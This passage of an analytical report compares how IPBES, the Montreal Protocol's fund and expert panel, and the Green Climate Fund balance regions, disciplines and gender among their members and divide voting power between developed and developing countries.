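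Equal regional seats had therefore ended the competition between regions and left the competition inside each region to the governments concerned.

### Who looks after the whole panel

The election procedure guarantees regional balance but leaves disciplinary balance largely to chance. Each region nominates exactly five people for its five seats, so the plenary has no alternatives to choose from. Suppose every region wants a few economists and anthropologists on the panel but thinks its own strongest candidates are ecologists. If each region nominates five ecologists and hopes that another will supply the other disciplines, all 25 members will be ecologists.

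The plenary could refuse to elect a region's candidates. But a government that objected to another region's candidate would invite objections to its own region's candidates, and because the election required consensus, one dissatisfied region could delay all of it.

IPBES has responded with advice. In 2013, the plenary urged the regional groups to consider the panel's overall balance when making nominations. The 2025 guidance suggested that each region draw up a shortlist of five to ten people, stay flexible, and consult other regions before settling on its final names. None of this is binding, and regions have little incentive to follow it. A region that gives up its preferred ecologist to supply an economist another region did not nominate bears the whole loss but gets only part of the benefit. Under a stronger rule, each region would keep its five seats but nominate eight people, and the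 plenary or a committee would make the final choice of five from each list, considering the makeup of the whole panel.

In IPBES's *Report on the review of the Platform* (2019), ten external reviewers found that pursuing regional and gender balance often produced slates that were "not well-rounded in terms of disciplines and relevant skills". They warned that this could eventually damage the platform's credibility.

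However, the regional seats are probably not the main cause of the shortage of experts from outside the natural sciences. In 2015 the two European groups had five seats each, like every other region, and each filled three of them with people from outside the natural sciences. The author groups have no reserved regional seats, but their share of natural scientists was similar. Natural scientists made up about 80% of the experts that the panel selected in one 2014 call, compared with 84% and 76% of the first two panels.

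A better explanation for the shortage of social scientists is that governments propose the experts they know. IPBES focal points sit mostly in ministries for environment, research or development. One respondent told the 2019 reviewers that environment departments have good links to "typical biodiversity scientists", so expert teams fill up with taxonomists while social scientists are hard to find. Regional seats make the shortage harder to fix, because nobody can move a seat from a region that has proposed only ecologists to one that has another economist available.

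Each additional criterion also shrinks the pool of eligible candidates. In 2015, 29 candidates were women, or about six per region on average. If one in five candidates, among both men and women, had trained outside the natural sciences, each region would have had roughly one woman from those fields to consider.

### Author groups without reserved places

The panel typically selects 80 to 150 experts for an assessment, a group much larger than the panel itself. The rules require these groups to have "appropriate representation" of developed countries, developing countries and economies in transition, but do not define "appropriate".

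*Engaging diverse experts in a global environmental assessment* (Timpte, Montana and colleagues, 2018) analysed the experts chosen in 2014 and 2015 for the first work programme. The table compares these experts' regional shares with those in the 2019 review and the fixed shares on the panel.

| UN regional group | Panel seats | Experts, end of 2015 | Experts, 2019 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 20% | 17% | 15% |
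| Asia-Pacific | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| Eastern Europe | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 20% | 18% | 17% |
| Western Europe and Others | 20% | 34% | 36% |

IPBES's own documents gave totals for the first period that ranged from 945 to 1,063 experts, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little, but the main pattern is clear enough. Without reserved places, Western Europe and Others had about a third of the experts, and Eastern Europe had half the share it has on the panel.

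Regional gaps were larger in some assessments than on average. In the 2019 figures, the Western Europe and Others group supplied 49% of the experts on the land degradation assessment and 44% on the pollination assessment. It also supplied 19% of the experts on the regional assessment of Africa, while Africa supplied 1% of those on the assessment of Europe and Central Asia.

Places were concentrated in a few countries too. Timpte and colleagues counted 761 experts nominated by 91 governments, and ten countries accounted for 42% of them. France had the most, with 46, followed by Japan, South Africa, Brazil, India, Australia, the United Kingdom, China, the United States and Germany. Half of these countries are outside the Western group, so a regional quota would have left much of the concentration in place. Africa, for example, could have filled a reserved share largely with South Africans.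 Twenty-two countries had one expert each, and about 30 member governments had none.

The imbalance began with the nominations. Western Europe and Others made between 40% and 62% of government nominations for the expert groups in the first two calls. The panel selected a smaller share of Western experts than governments had nominated. This may be partly because four-fifths of the panel's members came from other regions, but its written instructions to seek balance would have had the same effect.

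### Correcting a skewed pool

The second call for experts, in May 2014, shows how much selectors can raise the share of women above their share of nominations. IPBES received 635 nominations for two groups that would plan future assessments. Under 30% of the nominees, about 180 people, were women. The panel filled 154 places and gave 39% of them, about 60, to women.

A woman on the list therefore had roughly a one-in-three chance of selection, compared with one in five for a man. For an equal split, the panel would have had to select 77 women and 77 men, or 43% of the women and 17% of the men. The list had enough women in total, but it may not have had enough in each region and specialism, and the panel had to satisfy those criteria with the same 154 choices.

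The panel did not always correct the gender imbalance among nominees. In the first call, four months earlier, women were 30% of nominees and 32% of those selected. The panel did better over the longer run. The 2019 review reported that women were 22% of government nominees and 37% of all selected experts, though the second figure also includes experts whom other organisations nominated.

Social scientists made up only 4% of nominees in the second call, or about 25 people. Even if the panel had selected all of them, regardless of region or quality, they would have filled only about a sixth of the places. They filled 4% of the places, which matched their share of nominations but was well below that limit.

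One possible reason is that natural scientists did most of the selecting. They probably know the leading ecologists on a list by name but may find it hard to judge a political scientist's publications. Timpte and colleagues recommended a more multidisciplinary panel partly because its members bring in their own professional networks. The numbers cannot confirm this explanation, because the two planning groups also covered subjects that required many ecologists.

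### Attempts to widen the pool

In 2013, governments disagreed about whether organisations should be able to nominate authors. Some wanted complete control over nominations, and others wanted nominations to be open. They compromised by letting organisations such as scientific societies, universities and conservation groups supply up to 20% of the selected experts. This gave people whose governments would not nominate them another way to be selected.

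The panel exceeded the 20% cap on experts nominated by organisations. Organisations had nominated 38% of the candidates in the first call, and their nominees made up 20% to 30% of the experts selected for the groups that Timpte and colleagues examined. The share was especially high in the task force on Indigenous and local knowledge and in the regional assessments of Africa, Asia-Pacific and the Americas. The panel seems to have used these nominees where governments had put forward few candidates. The secretariat proposed revisiting the cap, but the plenary did not reopen the debate, and the IPBES assessment guide still gives a split of 80% government nominees to 20% organisation nominees.

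Raising the cap would probably improve the balance of disciplines more than the balance of regions. Of the 14 organisations with the most selected experts, ten had their headquarters in Western Europe. Very few experts came through businesses or Indigenous peoples' organisations.

A second remedy is to fill specific gaps after the first round of selection. The panel identifies which kinds of expert are still missing and invites governments and organisations to nominate more people. IPBES did this informally before governments adopted a procedure for it in 2016. The ozone treaty's technical panel similarly publishes a list of the expertise it lacks.

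Gap-filling is more precise than a general appeal for diversity. Focal points asked for an economist from Eastern Europe can contact a university, but if they hear only that IPBES values all disciplines, they will probably put forward the people they usually nominate. However, gap-filling takes time, and late recruits join a team that has already divided up the work. It also depends on focal points answering a second request when many did not answer the first. The regional shares in the 2019 review were almost the same as at the end of 2015, so gap-filling had at best kept the imbalance from growing.

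Fellowships work more slowly. Since 2015 IPBES has attached early-career researchers to its assessments, with training and a mentor, and it aimed the programme especially at people from outside the Western Europe and Others region. Stott, Tshidada and colleagues (2025), in *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030*, report that many participants regard the programme as one of the platform's best achievements. But no fellow had yet come from an Indigenous people or local community, and governments were still calling for better regional balance among fellows in 2026. IPBES now plans to count how many former fellows take roles in intergovernmental science panels, which would be a better measure of success than the number it trains.

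IPBES pays for experts from developing countries to attend meetings, but experts from developed countries must find their own funding. A small sociology department often cannot afford this, although a large ecological institute in Germany usually can. The rule helps regional balance but may reduce disciplinary balance among western experts.

The 2019 reviewers doubted that more numerical targets would help. They suggested that the nominations might be reasonably balanced given who was available, and wanted IPBES to find out why others did not apply. Possible reasons were that requests arrived during the holidays or in the wrong language, or did not explain how much work was involved. Governments also rarely learned why the panel had rejected their nominees, so they could not improve their next nominations.

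### Later panels and the 2026 election

The early gains did not last. Women held 32% of the panel's seats in the 2019 review and again in 2025. Stott and colleagues found that 24 of the 25 members then in office had a background in natural science, and only two had expertise in Indigenous and local knowledge. By that count, the share of members from outside natural science had fallen from 24% in 2015 to 4%.

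The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the reviewers counted members' backgrounds and not what they learned later. IPBES's own list includes sociology among one member's fields and environmental economics among another's, both in Eastern European seats, and several other members had worked on policy or governance. But even on a generous count, the panel has less disciplinary range than its name implies, ten years after Montana and Borie pointed out the problem.

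The bureau's record is worse, with three women among its ten members in 2015, two in 2019 and one in 2025. Each region has only two seats, so a regional group that wants to seat its most senior official and represent a second subregion has no seat left for improving gender balance.

In the 2025 review's survey, IPBES participants were more positive about the platform's regional balance than about its disciplinary balance. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that it lived up to its principle of balanced regional participation. Only about 60% thought that it nominated and selected experts in a transparent, balanced and inclusive way, and fewer than 60% were satisfied with its inclusion of the social sciences and humanities. The survey is weak evidence about governments as a whole, because its 195 valid responses came from people who chose to take part, and few were from Pacific island states.

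The election of February 2026 was a chance to change the panel, because 15 of the 25 members had served two terms and had to leave. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 February 2026* (2026), the regions presented their nominees and the plenary elected them, along with alternates, by acclamation. The process was much smoother than in the Asia-Pacific dispute of 2013, which suggests that governments accept the division of seats. The plenary again approved five separate regional choices without altering any of them.

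The new members include Stella Tsani, an economist in Athens, and Sebataolo Rahlao, who had been a lead author on IPBES's Africa assessment and coordinated a chapter on invasive species (Stellenbosch University, 2026). These two appointments are little evidence of the balance among the other 23 members. The National and Kapodistrian University of Athens' *Election of Associate Professor Stella Tsani to the Multidisciplinary Experts Panel* describes her as "representing" Western Europe and Others, although under the rules members do not represent their regions.

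### "Nature's contributions to people"

Wider expertise most clearly changed how IPBES describes what people get from nature. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment (2001–2005) had popularised the term "ecosystem services". Its categories included provisioning services such as food, regulating services such as flood control, and cultural services. IPBES moved to "nature's contributions to people", which it divides into material, non-material and regulating contributions.

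The change removed culture as a separate category. For example, if a salmon run feeds a village and is the centre of its yearly ceremony, the older scheme records the catch as a provisioning service and the ceremony as a cultural one. Under the newer scheme, the fish make both a material and a non-material contribution, and culture influences how people value both.

Supporters thought the new vocabulary would let assessments record values that prices don't reflect and include Indigenous ways of understanding nature. Many ecosystem-services researchers objected that their field already covered cultural and non-monetary values, and that a second vocabulary would confuse officials who were using the first.

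The 2019 reviewers largely agreed with the supporters. They credited social scientists with a major part in the new concept, in the platform's work on how people value nature, and in its conceptual framework, which recognises different world views. The reviewers took this list from a paper co-written by Robert Watson, then the chair of IPBES, so it is not an independent assessment. They also noted a concern that such work could "run ahead" of what governments had agreed.

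Governments adopted the conceptual framework in December 2013, when 21 of the panel's 25 members were natural scientists. A few people from other fields, together with outside experts and sympathetic ecologists, were evidently enough to change the terms of an assessment. The share of seats each discipline holds on a panel is therefore a poor guide to which ideas will prevail.

The term was still in use in February 2026, when governments negotiating a summary on business and biodiversity kept a statement that 14 of 18 categories of nature's contributions to people are in decline. A footnote traced the language to the first global assessment. But some respondents told Stott and colleagues that IPBES frames its assessments around its own concepts and terminology, which treaty bodies have to "translate" before they can use them. Others found the summaries too long and academic. These complaints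 concern more than this one term, but they fit the critics' prediction.

The new vocabulary made the assessments more complete and probably somewhat harder to use. The change offers little evidence about accuracy, because the dispute was over how to classify benefits, not whether they were declining. The continuing shortage of social scientists may matter more for practical advice. Ecologists can show that a pesticide is killing pollinators, but a government deciding what to do also needs to know how much a ban would cost farmers and whether they would comply.

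## The ozone treaty: equal seats and a majority on each side

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The treaty has 198 parties, including every member of the UN. Article 5 gives developing countries extra time to comply, so diplomats call them "Article 5" countries. In 2016 governments added the Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs replaced the older chemicals and do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

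Unlike the IPCC and IPBES, the Montreal Protocol commits governments to cut their use of particular chemicals, and it pays developing countries to do so. The committee that spends this money has equal numbers of seats for developed and developing countries, and its voting rule prevents either side from outvoting the other. The separate expert panel that gives technical advice has only a goal for the share of members from developing countries.

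### Seven seats on each side

The treaty's Multilateral Fund pays for work such as converting factories and training refrigeration technicians. *Funding for Good* (Birmpili, 2023), a presentation published by the UN Environment Programme, put the fund's total at about $4 billion for 9,300 projects in 144 developing countries.

An Executive Committee of 14 countries decides how to spend this money. Its terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*, give seven seats to Article 5 countries and seven to the rest. Each group picks its own members, and the Meeting of the Parties, the treaty's plenary, endorses them. Members serve for one calendar year. The chair alternates between the two groups, and the vice-chair comes from the other group. Italy chaired in 2025 and Lesotho in 2026.

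Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of each group. The committee has had this rule from the start. It appears in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, the rules of procedure for the interim fund. Amending those rules required the same double majority, so neither side could change them alone.

The groups do not match current wealth well. For 2026, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/19* lists Kuwait among the Article 5 members and Kazakhstan among the non-Article 5 members, although Kuwait is much richer per head. China, the world's second-largest economy, held an Article 5 seat in 2025.

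### Why donors accepted equal votes

*The Multilateral Ozone Fund* (1999) calls the equal voting powers "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". At the World Bank, votes broadly follow financial contributions, so the countries that provide most of the money have most of the votes. Industrialised countries gave up that advantage in the ozone fund, which governments created in London in 1990.

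The main reason was probably that China and India had not joined the treaty. Both expected rapid growth in refrigerator ownership, and if they met the demand with CFCs, they could cancel out much of the reduction elsewhere. Both wanted financial help before they would commit. Governments set the fund at $160 million for its first three years and offered up to $80 million more if additional countries joined, mainly to bring in China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

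China and India's bargaining strength explains why donors agreed to pay, but not why they agreed to share control. Many developing countries disliked the World Bank's system and preferred the UN's, in which each country has one vote. Under that system, which was the likely alternative to equal seats, recipients could have outvoted donors on how to spend the donors' money. Equal seats with a double majority gave donors less power than they had at the World Bank but still let them block any spending that most of them opposed.

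Donors also limited their commitment in other ways. The treaty obliges them to meet "agreed" incremental costs, not whatever costs a country claims. According to the Multilateral Fund, a donor can spend up to 20% of its contribution on projects it carries out directly with developing countries it chooses. The London text also stated that the arrangement was without prejudice to future arrangements on other environmental problems. Developing countries still asked for equal seats elsewhere, including on the Green Climate Fund, which has a different voting rule.

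### The arithmetic of the double majority

When all 14 members vote, two-thirds means ten votes, and a majority of each group means four out of seven.

| Developing countries in favour | Developed countries in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, because most developed countries are opposed |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, because it is one vote short of two-thirds |
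| 3 | 7 | 10 | Fails, because most developed countries' support cannot replace a developing-country majority |

Five opponents can block a decision wherever they come from, and four can do so if they all belong to the same group.

Equal seats and the two-thirds threshold already ensure a majority in each group in most cases, so the separate requirement for one changes few results. There are 15 ways to divide at least ten votes between two groups of seven, and the requirement rules out only two, seven to three and three to seven. It also lowers the number of members a side needs to block a decision on its own from five to four.

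The requirement matters much more in the Meeting of the Parties, which applies the same double majority to contested decisions about the fund. The treaty has 198 parties, so two-thirds is 132, and the fund has supported projects in 144 developing countries. If those countries voted together, they could reach two-thirds without any donors, and only the separate majority among the other parties would stop them from deciding how much donors should pay.

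Abstentions can also change the result. Suppose five developing and three developed countries support a project, while two developing countries and one developed country oppose it. If the other three developed countries also vote against it, the project has eight of 14 votes and fails. If they abstain, it has eight of 11 votes, which is more than two-thirds, and three of the four developed countries that voted are in favour. A donor that dislikes a project but does not want to block it can therefore abstain and let it pass.

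### Bargaining over incremental costs

Birmpili defines incremental costs as the difference between the status quo and compliance with the treaty. A factory has to make refrigerators anyway, so the fund pays only the extra cost of switching chemicals, though this still leaves much room for disagreement.

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 refrigerators a year. Converting its production line costs $600,000, and the new refrigerant adds $1 to the cost of each refrigerator. The total is $700,000 if the fund covers the extra running cost for one year, and $1 million if it covers four. If a company from a developed country owns 15% of the factory and the fund leaves out that share, the totals fall to $595,000 and $850,000. The definition does not determine how many years to count or how to treat foreign ownership.

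*The Multilateral Ozone Fund* treats this as a case of institutional learning, in which industrial and developing countries developed the notion of "all agreed incremental costs" and applied it. The Executive Committee's terms of reference let it do this by writing the criteria for eligible projects, approving those that cost more than $500,000, and hearing complaints from countries that disagree with decisions on smaller ones. The committee has also set cost-effectiveness thresholds, which limit how much the fund will pay for each kilogram of a chemical that a project eliminates.

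The double majority gave both sides a reason to compromise on these rules. Four developed countries could block a definition they thought too generous, as could four developing countries if they thought it too strict. Without agreement, factories would get no money and donors would have no reductions to show for their contributions. In the IPCC's dispute over its timetable, by contrast, governments that wanted more time benefited from every failed meeting. Equal blocking power is much more likely to produce a settlement when delay hurts both sides.

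Other procedures reduced the political pressure on individual decisions. Countries cannot speak about their own projects at committee meetings, so the agencies that carry out the work, such as the UN Development Programme and the World Bank, present them. The fund's secretariat reviews every request beforehand. Some payments depend on independent checks that a country has cut its use of the chemical. These procedures may have done as much as the voting rule to keep spending decisions technical.

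### A vote nobody has used

According to Birmpili, the committee's decisions "have always been adopted by consensus". The Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee* page nevertheless describes the committee as deciding by a two-thirds vote, and credits this rule with keeping either donors or recipients from dominating.

The option of voting can influence negotiations even if no one calls a vote. If consensus were the only option, one country could hold up a project until it got what it wanted. With a vote available, 13 members can outvote one, so a lone objector has good reason to settle for a small concession. An objector with three allies in its own group can hold out for more, because the four of them would defeat the project in a vote.

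But we would also expect unbroken consensus if the vote had no influence. Fourteen countries that meet several times a year may learn to get along. The threat of a vote is also weaker against some members than others. The committee could outvote Belgium without much risk, but outvoting the United States might cost the fund a large contribution. And the possibility of a vote does not always lead objectors to give way, as the IPCC's deadlock over its timetable shows.

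A recent dispute over the treaty's Implementation Committee offers some evidence. The committee's ten members review cases in which countries break the treaty's rules. In November 2025 the Eastern European regional group could not agree on a candidate for one of its seats on the committee. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) describes how Czechia nominated itself, with the support of 24 other countries. Russia objected that only a regional group could nominate a member, and Kyrgyzstan supported the objection. Shortly before, the same meeting had accepted Kazakhstan's self-nomination for the fund's Executive Committee without opposition.

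The disagreement was partly about which countries belonged to the region. Some members of the group wanted to exclude Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and three other Central Asian countries, which had taken part in the group for more than thirty years. The meeting finished after midnight without filling the seat, and governments scheduled an extraordinary meeting for the following July.

Before that meeting, the treaty's executive secretary said she hoped for consensus, because a vote would be the first under the Montreal Protocol. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) says that the regional group agreed to nominate Azerbaijan while delegates waited nearly an hour for the session to start. Uzbekistan had offered its own candidate but gave way, and the meeting elected Azerbaijan by acclamation.

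The prospect of a vote may have helped produce this compromise, though the group also had eight months to find another candidate. In the meantime, Russia had blocked a candidate with two dozen declared supporters. Governments were so reluctant to vote that one determined opponent had much more influence than the formal rules gave it.

### Equal votes do not determine the size of the fund

The Executive Committee decides how to use the fund, but the Meeting of the Parties decides its size. In July 2026 the treaty's expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027–2029. It later lowered the range to $1.230–1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reported that governments agreed in November on $695 million, including $360 million in new money and $335 million left unspent from earlier years.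 The total was 57% of the low end of the panel's revised range and 41% of the high end.

Even so, the fund may be large enough. Australia and the United States argued that the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed. About half of that budget, a record $965 million, was unspent money carried over, which gives their argument some support. They and other donors wanted the panel to base its estimates on actual consumption of the chemicals, not on the maximum that the treaty allows. China, Indonesia and others replied that obligations were growing and that funding should match the panel's figures. Small countries complained that their costs do not fall in proportion to their consumption. A Pacific island that uses very little refrigerant, for example, still needs to train technicians and customs officers.

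A double majority can stop donors from controlling how a fund spends its money, but it cannot easily make them contribute more. If developing countries block a budget they consider inadequate, they risk getting no new money.

### An expert panel with a goal of about half

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises governments on which alternatives to the controlled chemicals work, what they cost and how soon industry could adopt them. It has 19 members and five technical committees, which cover fire suppression, foams, the fumigant methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. More than 150 volunteers serve on the panel and its committees.

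The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (TEAP) sets an overall goal that "about 50 per cent" of experts come from Article 5 countries. Like the IPCC's rule for chapter teams, this is a target rather than a seat quota, but it is much more ambitious.

Members serve in a personal capacity, even those who work for companies, and they cannot also represent a country in the treaty's negotiations. TEAP prepares its reports by consensus, but the reports must reflect minority views "appropriately". Suppose 17 members think airlines could adopt a new fire-suppression gas within five years and two think certification will take ten. The panel can give the majority's estimate and explain why two members disagree, instead of letting them block the finding or settling on a vague phrase such as "in the medium term". A government planning its stocks of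 the old gas can then use both figures.

TEAP's rules do not provide for line-by-line approval by governments. The panel may add comments to its technical committees' reports, but it must forward the reports with no changes except agreed corrections.

A dispute over HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that chemical plants emit as a by-product, shows how this separation works. TEAP and the treaty's scientific panel found that emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements exceeded those estimated from reports and industrial data by 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes. In November 2025 one delegation wanted to ask for more detail about a gap in eastern China that began around 2015. Others objected to naming a region, and negotiators removed the reference from their decision. Consensus weakened what governments asked for but did not change the two panels' finding that a large amount of HFC-23 was unaccounted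 for.

### Advertising for missing expertise

TEAP publishes a matrix of the expertise it has and the expertise it needs. A government can see, for example, that a committee needs someone who has worked with foam manufacturers in developing countries, and look for such a person. Unlike with gap-filling at IPBES, governments can see what is missing before they make their main nominations.

The matrix reduces the conflict between geographical balance and expertise because a single entry can specify both. But it cannot increase the supply of candidates, and it still depends on national focal points.

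Governments have revised the panel's rules several times. The 1996 terms of reference, in another Ozone Secretariat document titled *Annex V*, included the goal of about 50%, the matrix and the duty to reflect minority views. Governments replaced those terms with the current ones in 2012 through the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*.

| | 1996 rules | 2012 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Developing-country members | About 50% | About 50%, plus appropriate expertise in the different alternatives |
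| Nominations to TEAP | By governments, or by TEAP after consulting the government concerned | By governments only, though TEAP can suggest names |
| Length of appointment | For governments to decide | Up to four years, renewable |
| Matrix | Public, with no fixed schedule | Public, with at least one update a year |
| Conflicts of interest | Annual disclosure | Annual disclosure, updates within 30 days and procedures for excluding members from particular topics |

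The 2012 revision gave governments more control over who joined TEAP. Under the older rules, TEAP could propose a member and then consult that person's government. It now needs the government's agreement before nominating anyone. An expert whose focal point is uncooperative therefore cannot join the panel, whereas IPBES and the IPCC accept nominations of authors from other organisations. The rules for the technical committees are looser, because their co-chairs appoint members in full consultation with the relevant government.

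### Experts from the industries under review

People who work in industry have much of the knowledge TEAP needs. A refrigerant manufacturer knows what its product costs to make, and an air-conditioning engineer knows how often systems leak. But their employers may gain or lose a lot from the panel's advice, and the UN's AI panel has the same problem.

The treaty admits such experts and requires them to disclose their interests. The 1996 rules obliged members to declare any company funding for their work on the panel and any business interests in the chemicals, in their alternatives or in products that contained them. Governments updated these disclosure rules through the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/19* and expanded them in 2012. Members must now also declare relevant interests of their partners and dependants, including shares, patents and consultancy work. The Ozone Secretariat's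 *TEAP members* page publishes signed declarations with each person's name and country.

A member can withhold confidential commercial information but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on the topic. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest, because the panel is supposed to include people who disagree.

The main weakness is that the panel largely polices itself. If talks with a TEAP member fail, the other members can exclude that person from a topic only if three-quarters of them agree. On a panel of 19, that means 14 of the other 18, so five members can block the exclusion. An advisory group of senior diplomats can help resolve such cases but cannot impose a decision.

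Disclosures also provide little information about past employment. In November 2025 Kuwait warned of conflicts of interest and bias in the task force that estimates the fund's needs. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members* page shows that its Brazilian co-chair retired in 2013 as director of the UN Development Programme's Montreal Protocol unit. The UN Development Programme carries out projects with the fund's money. The 2012 rules do not count expired interests as conflicts, and it would be hard to find people who understand the costs of these projects but have never worked on them. The United States instead objected that the task force concentrated on "maximalist" scenarios. Because the task force had to publish its calculations, governments could argue about particular assumptions and ask for alternatives.

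### How close the panel is to its goal

The panel still finds geographical balance difficult. In July 2026 it asked governments to help it better balance its membership by region, gender and age. Senegal called for more experts from developing countries, especially African ones, along with mentoring and regular renewal of the membership. Saudi Arabia wanted any reform to protect the representation of developing countries, including very hot ones, where some alternative refrigerants perform less well.

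The four appointments that governments approved in November 2025 all renewed the terms of committee co-chairs, two from Australia, one from the United States and one from Colombia, so they did not bring the panel closer to parity. Four people are too few to show the balance of the whole network, and reappointing experienced co-chairs has obvious benefits just before a major assessment. But each renewal leaves one fewer opening for someone new, and many of the panel's experts have served well over a decade.

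These appointments caused no public fight, unlike the seat on the Implementation Committee. That may be partly because the experts do not represent their countries, and partly because TEAP members do a great deal of unpaid work. The panel meets online at least once a month and in person three times a year.

As at IPBES, the secretariat usually pays travel costs only for experts from developing countries. TEAP told governments that keeping experts from developed countries for long periods was especially hard. The share of experts from developing countries could therefore reach 50% only because experts from developed countries leave, which would reduce the panel's expertise.

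In November 2026 governments agreed to restructure the medical and chemicals committee, have two other committees report less often, and hold fewer technical meetings in person. This should reduce the burden on volunteers, but it may give new members fewer chances to build the contacts that make them influential.

### Explaining the treaty's success

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the ozone layer is recovering. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing for the amendment's tenth anniversary, reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Almost all parties have met their first HFC targets.

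The ozone problem was unusually manageable, so the treaty's balanced institutions are probably not the only reason for this record. In the 1980s a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter. Regulators could therefore deal with a few producers instead of millions of users. Some of these companies could also sell the substitutes, which gave them a commercial reason to accept controls. TEAP's work is also narrow. Engineers can test whether a foam insulates well without CFCs, for example, and the answer does not depend much on where they come from.

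Comparing chemicals within the treaty helps to separate these explanations, because the representation rules are the same for all of them.

| Chemical and use | Circumstances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs in refrigerators, sprays and foam | Few producers and workable substitutes | Phase-out |
| Halon 1301 in aircraft engines and cargo holds | No substitute in use | Continued reliance on existing stocks |
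| Methyl bromide for treating traded goods against pests | Substitutes for many uses, but an exemption from the controls | Continued emissions |
| Nitrous oxide, partly from farming | Very large number of sources | No controls under the treaty |

Halon 1301 shows how much substitutes matter. Aircraft now in production will need it for at least 50 years, but TEAP's fire-suppression committee expects supplies to run out around 2035, give or take four years. Equal seats and a public expertise matrix have not solved that problem. Effective substitutes are not enough either. Atmospheric concentrations of methyl bromide have stopped falling because exempt uses continue, even where such substitutes exist. New Zealand and China have sharply reduced their consumption of methyl bromide, while India and Pakistan have increased theirs.

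Nitrous oxide is a harder test for the treaty's institutions. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking the expert panels for more information about it, then withdrew the proposal to consult other African countries. Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and several others argued that developing countries depended on nitrous oxide for agriculture and already had enough obligations. The EU, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and South Africa were willing to discuss it. The institutions have made cooperation easier where industry could change at a tolerable cost, but have not made governments as willing to regulate farming.

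The voting rule may still have been important. Even a technically easy phase-out would have failed if China and India had stayed outside the treaty and built their refrigerator industries around CFCs. Shared control made the offer of money more credible, because recipients knew that donors could not change the conditions alone. However, the treaty also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out would have become increasingly expensive. Governments still use trade restrictions to enforce the treaty. In 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in one group of chemicals after it repeatedly exceeded its limits. China and India joined when they faced both the offer of money and the threat of trade restrictions, so it is impossible to say how much of their decision was due to equal votes.

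## The Green Climate Fund: equal seats, consensus and the turn to voting

The Green Climate Fund (GCF) pays for projects in developing countries that cut greenhouse gas emissions or help people adapt to climate change. Governments set it up in 2010 under the UN climate convention, and its board approved the first projects in 2015. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the board, as they do on the ozone fund's committee. The ozone committee could always vote if it could not reach consensus, but the GCF's board had no voting procedure until 2019.

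### Twelve seats on each side

The board has 24 members, twelve from developed countries and twelve from developing countries. Each group also supplies one of the two co-chairs, who change every year. *The Deciding Factor* (Hopkins and Rastogi, 2023), a working paper from the fund's evaluation unit, reports that Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean each hold three of the developing countries' seats. Small island states have one, the least developed countries (a UN category for the poorest) have one, and the last goes to developing countries outside these groups.

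The fund's founding document requires the board to decide by consensus and to write a procedure for when consensus fails. The board tried to write one in Barbados in 2014. Several developed countries wanted to weight votes by financial contributions, which they said would encourage larger pledges, according to Marian Feist's commentary for the LSE (2018). Developing countries refused because they thought every member of an equal board should have an equal say. The board went another five years without a procedure.

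In the meantime, members used their vetoes on individual projects. In 2017 the United Kingdom refused to back grants for rural development in Argentina and Paraguay, according to Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*. In October 2018 the United States blocked a Chinese proposal for a green investment fund in Shandong province. Japan had also raised concerns but chose not to block it, according to Climate Home News' *US-China trade war spills into Green Climate Fund* (2019). The African countries' representative blamed the US-China trade war for the veto. Kalinowski (2020), in *Institutional Innovations and Their Challenges in the Green Climate Fund*, reports that the United States feared the money would pay for commercial research and make Chinese companies more competitive. The United States had by then withheld $2 billion of its pledge, so a government that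 had stopped paying could still block projects that other countries would fund.

Kalinowski also describes less visible problems. Because the fund was young, members treated each project as a precedent and fought over it. The veto also meant that members might retaliate by judging a proposal on how its sponsor had treated theirs.

### The failed meeting of July 2018

At its July 2018 meeting in Songdo, South Korea, the board spent two of the four days agreeing on an agenda and approved no projects. It left 11 funding bids worth nearly $1 billion undecided, and the executive director, Howard Bamsey, resigned for what he called "pressing personal reasons" (Climate Home News' *Australia head of UN climate fund resigns, board meeting collapses*).

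The fund had problems besides consensus. It was running out of money, and members disagreed about whether they had to settle certain policies before asking donors for more, according to Down To Earth's *Despite growing demand for climate fund, nations fail to agree on replenishment process*. The developing countries' co-chair, Paul Oquist, was absent because of unrest in Nicaragua. Oxford Climate Policy attributes part of the trouble to a dispute within one side, where some members felt their own co-chair had not consulted them properly about the draft agenda.

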